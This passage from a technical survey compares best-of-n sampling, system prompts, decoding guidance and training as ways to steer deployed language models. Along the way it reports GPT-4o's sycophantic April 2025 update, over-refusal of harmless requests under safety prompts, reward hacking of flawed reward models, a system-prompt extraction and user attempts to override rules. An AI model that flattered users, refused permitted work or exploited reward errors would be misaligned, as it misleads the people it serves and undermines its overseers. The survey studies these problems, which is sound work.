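*Best-of-Better-$N$* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) builds on this idea. For each question, the method retrieves relevant examples that have earned high rewards, and the reference model rewrites them in the format and style of the task. The rewritten examples go into the prompt, and best-of-n then runs as usual. Lei and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such examples shift a model's answers towards the high-reward region. In tests on safety and mathematical reasoning with several reference models, they report that the method gets better results with the same number of draws and needs fewer draws to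 reach a given result.

The method is less simple than a fixed prompt because the examples change with every question, so the operator cannot compute them once and reuse them. It also weakens the guarantee on how far best-of-n can move a model. The limit, 1.84 nats for 16 draws, now applies to the distance from the prompted model, whose answers may already be far from the original model's. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, that kind can be selected both as an example and as the final answer.

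## System prompts as controls on deployed models

Most chatbots run on models that developers have already tuned to answer like assistants, so the operator does not need to supply examples of that behavior. The operator writes a system prompt that gives the model a role and a set of rules. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring system prompts to fine-tuning, which are that they are cheaper and quicker to revise and let one model serve many products. An operator can edit the prompt and apply the new version to the next conversation within hours. If the operator publishes the prompt, anyone can read the model's instructions, but a reader can learn almost nothing by looking at its weights.

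Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a free chat service. Operators use these prompts to supply background information, output formats, personalities, content policies and safety measures. One prompt sets up an assistant that writes sales emails in a neutral tone, to one prospect at a time, and declines to discuss anything else. Another has the model play a duck that may answer only with quacks and descriptions of its movements. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 guardrails, which are rules that a response clearly either follows or breaks. The average for all system prompts is probably lower, because Mu and colleagues discarded prompts without guardrails.

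### Changing a deployed model in days

In April 2025, OpenAI used a system prompt to correct its model's behaviour after an earlier system prompt had helped to cause the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 25 April made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 29 April, Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a message from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and that the company had rolled out a first fix the night before. OpenAI also began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

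The first fix therefore reached users within four days of the launch and needed no training run. But a bad instruction reaches users just as quickly. The old prompt told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", which looks harmless. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The prompt was probably only part of the cause, since OpenAI later restored an earlier version of the model, and its plan to prevent a repeat covered training techniques as well as system prompts. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that the company had trained and deployed a model with goals so different from those it wanted. He pointed out that OpenAI's model specification has a section against sycophancy.

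Outsiders could compare the two prompts only because a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator shared text that he said he had tricked GPT-4o into revealing. A prompt extracted this way may contain errors, though McLaughlin's message confirms that the system prompt was at fault.

### Suppressing habits learned in training

Because Anthropic publishes the full system prompts for its Claude models, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) could measure how well a prompt corrects a habit a model picked up in training. Developers tune a model on many datasets, each with its own purpose, and the model can learn accidental patterns from the mixture. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

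A search program looks for such failures by having one model write prompts with a chosen set of features, such as formal wording or a question about physics, and another model score each response for a particular fault. The program then draws more often on the features that led to high scores. Without a system prompt, 52% of the final 75 responses it found for Haiku 4.5 contradicted the user without reason, and in a separate search all 75 refused a harmless request. These figures come from a deliberate search for the worst cases, so they do not show how often users encounter the faults.

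With Anthropic's published prompts in place, the search still found some failures, but far fewer, and they recurred less often. Murray and colleagues suggest that the prompts may directly counteract the habits by describing the intended behaviour in detail. They also suggest that the extra text may help by itself, because the model learned some of the habits from short questions with nothing before them.

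Evidence for the second explanation comes from Tülu 3, an open model that had learned to reject true statements about who invented what. Putting almost any earlier exchange before the question reduced the rejections. The model had learned the habit from examples in which it rightly rejects a false claim about an invention, yet even ten such examples before the question left the rejection rate lower than with none. An operator therefore cannot assume that a prompt works because of what it says, or that a short prompt would suppress the same habits. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, but the search program is public, so others can repeat the test.

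### What a safety prompt changes inside the model

A safety prompt is a system prompt that tells the model how to avoid causing harm. It might help the model recognise harmful requests, or it might only make the model more willing to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations on eight open chat models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters.

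The researchers wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests of similar length, all beginning "How to" and matched by verb. For example, they paired a request about how to construct a false story to deceive people with one about how to construct a sturdy bridge. They then recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of the input and plotted these states in two dimensions. A straight line could largely separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones even without a safety prompt, and adding the prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. The prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model was more likely to refuse.

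The models' answers are consistent with this. The following figures are averages over the eight models, calculated from their individual results. Each model answered every request 20 times.

| Safety prompt | Harmful requests that the model helped with | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1% |
| Official Llama 2 prompt | 5% | 8% |
| Official Mistral prompt | 8% | 5% |
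| Shortened Llama 2 prompt | 13% | 6% |

The benefit of a system prompt depended on the model's earlier training. The chat version of Llama 2, which had extensive safety training, helped with none of the harmful requests even without a prompt. The official prompt therefore could not improve that result, and it raised refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 21%. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 had much less safety training and still helped with 55% of harmful requests when given the shortened prompt.

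Zheng and colleagues then tried to get the benefit without the extra refusals. They replaced the words of the safety prompt with trainable vectors, adjusted to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. This took only 200 example requests and left the model's weights unchanged. On a separate set of harmful requests, the models helped with an average of 1.4%, down from 10.3% under the Llama 2 prompt. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 7.1% to 2.0%.

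The optimised prompt lacks two of the usual advantages of a system prompt. An operator needs access to the model's internals to create it, and nobody can read it. When Zheng and colleagues converted the vectors back into the nearest words, they got almost exactly the original text, so publishing that text would not explain why the model behaved differently.

### Following many rules at once

Models struggle to follow long system prompts even when nobody is trying to break the rules. Mu and colleagues took the prompt for a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring specific text under a specific condition. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose towards 20. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may manage longer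 lists.

Models struggle to follow every rule in a long system prompt partly because small error rates accumulate. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it follows all of them 77% of the time with five rules and 36% with twenty.

Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on how the prompt is written. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ten variations of each prompt in IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Some variations rephrase the request, some add an unrelated instruction, and others change a detail such as the required length. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but handled all ten variations correctly only about 78% of the time. If its failures were independent, that figure would be 66%, so they seem to cluster on particular tasks.

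Dong and colleagues put the instructions in the user's message, so their results apply to system prompts only by analogy. Mu and colleagues found that a model's ability to follow instructions from the user does not always carry over to the system prompt. Operators can change a prompt in minutes, but they still need to test each new version because a small edit can have unexpected effects.

A system message can also make the model worse at its main task. Yeo and Kim measured this with 2,258 pairs of a system message and a question about an image. Each message set a rule, such as adopting a persona, answering in a certain data format, or listing the positions of objects before answering. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer was correct and, separately, whether it followed the rule. In a second version of every test, the user told the model to ignore the rule. The figures below are percentages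 for six of the 16 models.

| Model | Accuracy, default prompt | Accuracy, with a rule | Rule followed, user cooperates | Rule followed, user objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 79.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 41.9 | 52.5 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 60.5 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 73.0 | 40.3 | 55.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.1 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 8.4 |

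Every model, including the strongest, lost at least 30% of its accuracy when a rule was added. The size of the loss may be specific to this test, because GPT-5.1 wrote the rules to cover a wide range of demands, and many of them have little to do with the question. The judge may also have marked down some correct answers for their unusual form. An operator whose rules suit the task may lose much less, but would need to measure accuracy with the prompt in place to find out.

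### Why adherence depends on training

In the table's last two columns, GPT-5.4 followed the system message almost as often when the user objected as when the user cooperated, whereas compliance fell by more than 50 percentage points for the largest Qwen model. That model, with 32 billion parameters, gave way most often in the Qwen family. Yeo and Kim suggest that larger models adhere less to the system message because they have become better at following users' instructions. Even a polite personal request cut the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance from 55.1% to 25.5%.

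A system prompt is text in a language model's input, and the model learns from training examples to give it priority. No code enforces that priority the way an operating system enforces an administrator's privileges. Mu and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 followed system prompts poorly. Its published input format puts the system message before the conversation without labelling it, and they infer that following system prompts was not a major priority for its developer.

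"A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness" tested whether training makes a model follow system prompts more reliably. A Claude model wrote about 18,500 user messages for 1,850 real system prompts, and roughly half of the messages tempted the assistant to break a rule. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on good answers to these messages, together with other conversations, and then trained with DPO. The resulting model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1 on every benchmark in the paper, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini specifically to give system prompts priority.

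Reasoning before answering is a less dependable remedy. OpenAI's o3-mini was substantially better than GPT-4o at following system prompts, especially when it had to find a relevant rule in a long conversation, but its advantage was smaller when instructions conflicted. In Yeo and Kim's tests, turning on extended reasoning generally helped the GPT-5.4 models and often made the Claude models worse. They attribute the difference to how each developer trained its models.

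### Strengthening the system prompt during decoding

An operator who cannot retrain the model can still amplify the system prompt's effect on each token. Mu and colleagues did this with classifier-free guidance, contrasting the model's logits with and without the system prompt, as PREADD does for an added instruction. This improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most benchmarks but helped the version they had trained with DPO little or not at all. They suggest that guidance amplifies a mechanism for obeying system prompts that the model already has. If a model ignores its system prompt completely, the two sets of logits are identical and guidance has no effect.

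Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, add a learned signal to the contrast. At each step, their method considers the ten tokens with the highest logits and picks the one with the highest value of

z(v) + λ · r(v) + α · (z(v) − z_neutral(v))

z(v) is the token's logit under the real system prompt, z_neutral(v) is its logit under a neutral prompt, and α sets the strength of the contrast. The reward r(v) comes from a small network that Kim and colleagues attach to the frozen model. The network processes the system prompt separately from the conversation and scores how well each token fits the prompt. They trained it on about 65,000 examples, each with a system prompt, a question, and a better and a worse answer. They set λ to 0.05 and α to 2.

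Suppose the system prompt asks for formal letters and the model is choosing between "Hey" and "Dear". Under the real prompt their logits are 5.0 and 4.6, so greedy decoding would pick "Hey". Under the neutral prompt they are 5.5 and 3.8. With rewards of 2 and 6, SyRuP gives "Hey" 5.0 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 4.1 and "Dear" 4.6 + 0.3 + 1.6 = 6.5, so it picks "Dear".

Kim and colleagues compared the method with other techniques that leave the weights unchanged. On a benchmark with varied system prompts, an AI judge's average score for Qwen2.5 1.5B, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.25 to 3.95. The contrast alone reached 3.68 and the learned reward alone reached 3.43. They also tested the same model on instructions that a program can check, counting an answer as correct only if it followed all of them:

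| Method | One turn, no conflict | One turn, user conflicts | Several turns, no conflict | Several turns, user conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 28.7% | 12.2% | 23.7% | 6.5% |
| GenARM | 40.7% | 19.2% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| SyRuP | 45.1% | 24.2% | 49.4% | 25.0% |

SyRuP helped most in long conversations with conflicting instructions, but the model still failed three-quarters of those tests. On IFEval, where the instructions do not conflict, SyRuP's lead over GenARM disappeared with Llama 3.1 8B (71.2% vs. 71.4%). Kim and colleagues did not compare SyRuP with a model fine-tuned to follow system prompts, so their results do not show whether it could replace the training that Mu and colleagues found effective.

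Generation takes 2.18 times as long with SyRuP, mainly because the model runs a second time for the neutral prompt. The learned reward alone adds only 4% to generation time, but the operator has to train a separate reward network for each model. Too much weight on either signal lowered the judge's scores.

Kim and colleagues also warn that a model that follows its system prompt more closely will do so even when the instructions are hidden or undesirable. Guidance of this kind would probably strengthen the effect of a prompt that tells the model to match the user's tone, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

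## The case for training: what sampling cannot reach and what it costs

System prompts work best on models whose developers trained them to follow system prompts. Advocates of training argue that selecting among sampled answers likewise depends on what training has already made likely. They add that selection requires extra computation for every question.

### Good answers that the model rarely gives

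If 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers to a prompt is good, best-of-16 has a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶) of drawing at least one good answer. The rest of the time, even a perfect reward model has only bad answers to choose from.

| Share of answers that are good | Chance that 16 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 99.0% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 81.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | 299 |
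| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 29,956 |

By the earlier formula, matching a trained model whose KL divergence from the reference model is D nats takes about e^(D+1) draws. That is 55 draws for 3 nats, 400 for 5 and 60,000 for 10. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, write that competing with the best post-training methods may take between 1,000 and 60,000 draws. One of their GPUs could hold 120 answers at once, so generating 60,000 together would take 500 GPUs for a single question.

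These figures can overstate the advantage of training, because KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, not how much it has improved. Gui and colleagues found that estimated divergence corresponded poorly to changes that people would notice, and that answer length varied a lot without affecting the estimate. If a trained model has moved 10 nats but only 4 of those nats raise the reward, about 150 draws could match the useful part. Beirami and colleagues conclude that very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence are possible with fewer than 1,000 draws.

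Increasing an already large n can also bring little benefit. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers chosen from 3,840 draws with answers chosen from 120. The larger sample won 76.1% of the time for Mistral 7B, 59.2% for Llama 3 8B and 53.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned. These rates are well below the roughly 97% expected under the reward model's own scores, since the larger sample contains 3,840 of the 3,960 draws.

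A small n is often enough when a model already gives decent answers and the operator wants slightly better ones. The limits of sampling matter more for an untuned model, or for a long task in which every step has to be right. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only 1 answer in 1,024 is completely correct. Training that raises the success rate per step to 80% makes 11% of answers correct, and 16 samples would then include a correct one 84% of the time. Selecting block by block, with four candidates per step and a reward model that always recognises a correct one, would make 52% of answers correct without any training, but such a reward model may not exist.

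A developer who trains the model also has to find good answers by sampling, but what the model learns from one prompt can carry over to others. If good behaviour appears in 1 answer in 1,000, sampling two answers to each of 10,000 training prompts will produce about 20 examples of it. Training on them can make the behaviour more likely on every similar prompt, whereas best-of-n has to search again for each prompt.

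The gains from training can also compound. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, then repeats the process on the improved model. The best of n draws falls below percentile t with probability tⁿ, so the best of n such answers does so with probability (tⁿ)ⁿ, the same as best-of-n². Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 would therefore equal best-of-65,536, with a divergence of up to 10.1 nats from the original model. If the best answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, it would reach 0.2% after one round and 64% after ten.

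That calculation assumes perfect imitation. On a summarisation task, Sessa and colleagues found that the reward levelled off when they trained a model to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 sampling from the original model, but kept rising when they repeated rounds of imitating best-of-2 or best-of-4. Repetition also compounds any errors in the reward model.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

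Let T be the cost of training, g the cost of generating one answer and s the cost of scoring it. A trained model costs g per answer and best-of-n costs n(g + s), so selection costs (n − 1)g + ns more. Training pays for itself after

T / [(n − 1) · g + n · s]

answers. Suppose that training costs $20,000, an answer costs $0.002 and a score costs $0.0005. Best-of-16 then adds $0.030 for generation and $0.008 for scoring, and training breaks even after about 526,000 answers. These prices are only illustrative, but the formula works with any others.

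| Draws (n) | Extra cost per answer | Answers until training breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.008 | 2,500,000 |
| 16 | $0.038 | 526,000 |
| 64 | $0.158 | 127,000 |
| 1,000 | $2.50 | 8,000 |
| 60,000 | $150 | 133 |

At n = 16, a chat service that answers a million questions a day would recover the cost of training in about half a day. An internal tool that answers 500 a day would take almost three years, and its operator would probably have replaced the model by then.

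The calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers and that one training run is enough. Sessa and colleagues tried four strengths of the KL penalty and found that REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was quite sensitive to the choice. Four runs at $20,000 each would raise the break-even point to 2.1 million answers. A developer may also have to train again when the base model or the desired behaviour changes, whereas an operator using best-of-n can switch to a new reward model immediately.

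Training can pay for itself even if the operator keeps using selection. In the experiment by Mudgal and colleagues, block selection with 8 candidates from a DPO-trained model did about as well as with 32 candidates from the model without DPO. At the prices above, this saves $0.06 per answer and recovers the $20,000 training cost after about 333,000 answers.

Selection can also make users wait longer. Sun and colleagues point out that drawing more answers barely increases the time taken, because a GPU can generate them in parallel, but the operator has to wait for the longest answer before choosing. If lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 500 tokens, the average answer has 300 tokens, but the longest of 16 has 476 on average.

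The reward model also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, one with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes, as much as a language model of the same size.

Selection adds proportionally less computation when the prompt is long, because all the candidates start from the same prompt and the operator can process it once and store the result. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens and answers of 300 tokens, a single answer requires processing 4,300 tokens, and 16 answers with a shared prompt require 8,800, about twice as many. With a prompt of 100 tokens, best-of-16 requires about 12 times as many tokens as a single answer. The increase in time or money is larger than these token counts suggest, because a GPU processes prompt tokens in bulk, much faster than it generates answer tokens, and the reward model has to process the prompt too.

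Caching also reduces the computation needed to control a model with a long prompt, but the cached results still take up memory and the model must use them to generate every new token. Training the model to behave as if the prompt were there, as in context distillation, removes this overhead.

### Stopping poor answers early

Best-of-n finishes even the answers that are unlikely to be chosen, and Sun and colleagues observed that it also wastes memory. A GPU stores the results of calculations for every token of every answer, so a batch that just fits in memory at the end of generation leaves most of it empty at the beginning.

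Their method, speculative rejection, uses this memory to start many more answers. When the memory is almost full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the program drops the lowest-scoring half, or another share the operator has chosen. The remaining answers continue until the memory fills again, and the process repeats. The program returns the finished answer with the highest score.

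Suppose the GPU can hold 120 complete answers of equal length and the program starts 5,000. The memory fills when the answers reach 2.4% of their full length. After six rounds of dropping half, 78 answers remain, and the program completes them. In total, it generates as much text as about 440 complete answers, or 9% of what best-of-5,000 would generate.

With Llama 3 8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in a similar time. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it beat best-of-120 69.4% of the time for Mistral 7B, 73.6% for Llama 3 8B and 55.5% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Sun and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the Instruct model to its shorter answers, which leave less time for rejection. They ran best-of-n with a standard software function and speculative rejection with their own optimised system, so some of the saving may come from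 the software.

These savings make a very large n more affordable, but a trained model still costs less per answer. At the earlier prices, generating the equivalent of 440 answers costs $0.88 per question, so training would break even after about 23,000 questions, or sooner if scoring costs are included.

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, object that an ordinary reward model scores unfinished text poorly. For answers of more than 128 tokens, they found little correlation between the score after a third of the answer and the final score. Sun and colleagues had found a substantial correlation after 256 tokens, in an example with 1,000 answers to one prompt. The correlation may depend on the reward model and the length of the answer. Speculative rejection can also tolerate fairly noisy scores, because it only needs some of the best answers to stay in the top half at each round.

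TreeBoN drops weak answers early and replaces them with new continuations of the strong ones. In the main setup, the reference model writes the first quarter of the maximum length for 128 answers. The program keeps the best 32 and has the model continue each in four ways, which gives 128 again. After four such stages, a reward model chooses among the complete answers. TreeBoN generates as much text as best-of-128, but it can store and reuse the calculations for each shared opening.

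Qiu and colleagues score unfinished text by comparing a DPO-trained model with the reference model, much as weak-to-strong search compares a small model before and after tuning. They divide each token's log ratio by the length of the text so far, so early tokens count most.

When TreeBoN and best-of-128 used the same amount of computation, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers about 60% to 65% of the time across four datasets. TreeBoN also solved a larger share of grade-school maths problems, by up to 9 percentage points. When it started only 8 answers instead of 128, using 6.3% of the computation, its win rate was still 55%. That result comes from 100 prompts and three runs, so it is better evidence for TreeBoN matching best-of-128 with less computation than for beating it.

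TreeBoN only partly counters the case for training, because someone has to train the DPO model first. An operator who has that model could use its answers directly, generating only one per question. The counterargument is stronger if the operator can reuse an existing DPO model to guide a different model.

Another way to save computation is to stop drawing answers when the next one is unlikely to be worth its cost. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) does this with an adaptive version of best-of-n. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, one more draw raises it by (1 − u)²/2 on average. The gain is 0.125 at u = 0.5 but only 0.005 at u = 0.9. An operator who values a rise from 0 to 1 at $1 and pays $0.0025 per scored answer should stop at a percentile of about 0.93, which takes 14 draws on average. In practice, the operator has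 to estimate the percentiles.

### Spending the same computation on either approach

A fair comparison of training and sampling would give both the same reward model and count all the computation, including training. Mudgal and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence, not equal computation. Faria and Smith took a majority vote among 1,024 answers from their DPO model, so their comparison left out the computation a trained model can save by generating only one answer.

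*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified theoretical model in which a developer can spend a budget on more training examples or on more candidates per question. Adding candidates is the better choice when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This agrees with the argument about reach, since good answers are rarer on hard tasks. Because the theoretical model is simple enough to solve with equations, it cannot show how many extra candidates are worth one training example in a real system.

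*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) tests reinforcement learning and inference-time methods on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each training step for the smaller models uses 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems. The inference-time methods based on Markov chains, which repeatedly rewrite an answer, were hard to run efficiently. The paper times only inference, so its results do not show how many questions a trained model must answer before the time saved at inference makes up for the time spent on training.

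### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Distillation combines the two approaches by training a model to give, in a single draw, the answers that best-of-n would select. The simplest version fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, but Gui and colleagues found that this brought only marginal improvement, partly because it discards the other candidates. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst of the n answers. The theory of best-of-n fixes how far the training should separate the two. Averaged over such pairs, the logarithm of the best answer's probability relative to the worst should rise by

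(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.2. BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than other training methods for a similar change in answer length, a side effect the researchers wanted to avoid. BOND combines fine-tuning on selected answers with reinforcement learning that rewards an answer according to its percentile. It achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE at any of the four penalty strengths, and Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also reports high rewards from models that stay close to the reference model and need no more compute to run.

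Distillation removes the cost of extra draws, but the operator can no longer change n or replace the reward model without training again.

### Training a model for the way it will be sampled

Some researchers keep selection and change the training to suit it. Suppose one model always gives answers of quality 0.7, while another gives answers of quality 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The first is better for a single draw because the second averages 0.6. With best-of-4, the second averages 0.86 because at least one of its four answers has quality 0.9 94% of the time. Ordinary training would favour the first model even if the operator planned to use best-of-4.

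Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that, for any inference-time procedure, the best model to train is the one that maximises the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, with a transformed reward. Their practical method converts each reward score into a percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, transforms the percentiles to suit the procedure, and trains the model on the result. On tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, this improved win rates after selection by 3% to 8% over leading training methods.

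The same framework covers attackers who repeat a harmful request until the model complies. The developer then has to assume that users will see the worst of n answers, and would now prefer the first model above to the second. The worst of four answers averages 0.7 for the first model and 0.34 for the second.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several rewards. In its example, an answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One reward, 1 − y², is highest at 0, and the other, 1 − (1 − y)², is highest at 1. Training on the average of the two produces a model that always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 on either reward. If the operator will use best-of-2 with either reward, the best model spreads its answers uniformly over the range from 0 to 1, and the selected answer earns 0.83 on that reward on average.

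The same pattern appeared when a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model was trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. With best-of-4, the model achieved a better trade-off between the two than ordinary training did. The trained models were only about 0.1 nats from the starting model, so the experiment covers only small changes.

An operator who trains a model this way must also pay for selection. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) argues that training for best-of-n justifies models that are less coherent on average but more capable at their best, because a bad answer does no harm if another candidate succeeds. An operator who later switches to single answers to save money loses that protection. In the example with two rewards, a single draw from the evenly spread model averages 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary one. Takakura and colleagues found that without selection, their models did not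 outperform ordinarily trained ones.

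## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Selection and training both favour whatever the reward model scores highly, so its mistakes affect both. Advocates of selection argue that best-of-n with a small n stays close to the reference model and has little room to exploit those mistakes. Critics reply that best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring candidate, and a very high score is often a sign that the reward model is wrong.

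### The winner's curse

The answer selected for its high score usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out the same problem in auctions, where every bidder estimates what the item is worth and the winner is often someone who overestimated it.

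Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of any score is error. With both variances set to 1, best-of-n gives these averages:

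| Draws (n) | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and quality grows with n, but quality keeps rising too. Errors of this kind make selection less effective, but they never make more selection harmful. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments, so they concluded that something else was also going wrong. They mainly blame answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

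### Selection and training against the same flawed score

Measuring this with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

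One question shows what can happen. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the model's best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are erratic, and the best of 30,000, a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many questions, though, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in gold score fitted these curves:

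- Best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, β sets how strongly it bends back down, and each method has its own values for both. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the operator could optimise against them further before the score started to fall.

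The following table illustrates the pattern from the experiments with invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.18 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Draws needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | About 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 nats | About 150 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 nats | About 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
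| 36 nats | Out of reach | – | 1.06 |
| 100 nats | Out of reach | – | 0.86 |

Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize the proxy score. Best-of-n therefore looks more fragile on this measure, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning seems to come from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the true one.

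The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold, so it needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n, but its gold score then peaked higher. In this experiment, best-of-n therefore had the advantage for small improvements and reinforcement learning for large ones. The experiment had no human judges, and every proxy learned from a single gold model, so the results don't capture any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

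During training, a developer can also pause, collect new comparisons of the partly trained model's answers, update the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues analysed this remedy but did not test it. If the coefficients stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, using k rounds raises the final gold score by β·d·ln k. With the invented coefficients and d = 6, two rounds add 0.75. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short.

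### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a new prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes among the remaining answers, so the most anyone can do is find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones. The best of m draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln m) above average. A KL limit of K nats sets a separate ceiling, and together they give

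gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

With p = 1% and 100,000 comparisons, the data term is 7.6 nats and the ceiling is 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, they are 9.9 nats and 4.5σ, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 14%. An operator should therefore let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit gives up some of the possible improvement, and a higher one risks reward hacking.

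The ceiling applies to any method that learns about quality only from the comparisons, whether it trains a model or selects among samples. The theory unrealistically treats the reward of every unseen answer as unknown, whereas real reward models can generalise to answers that nobody compared. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on language models.

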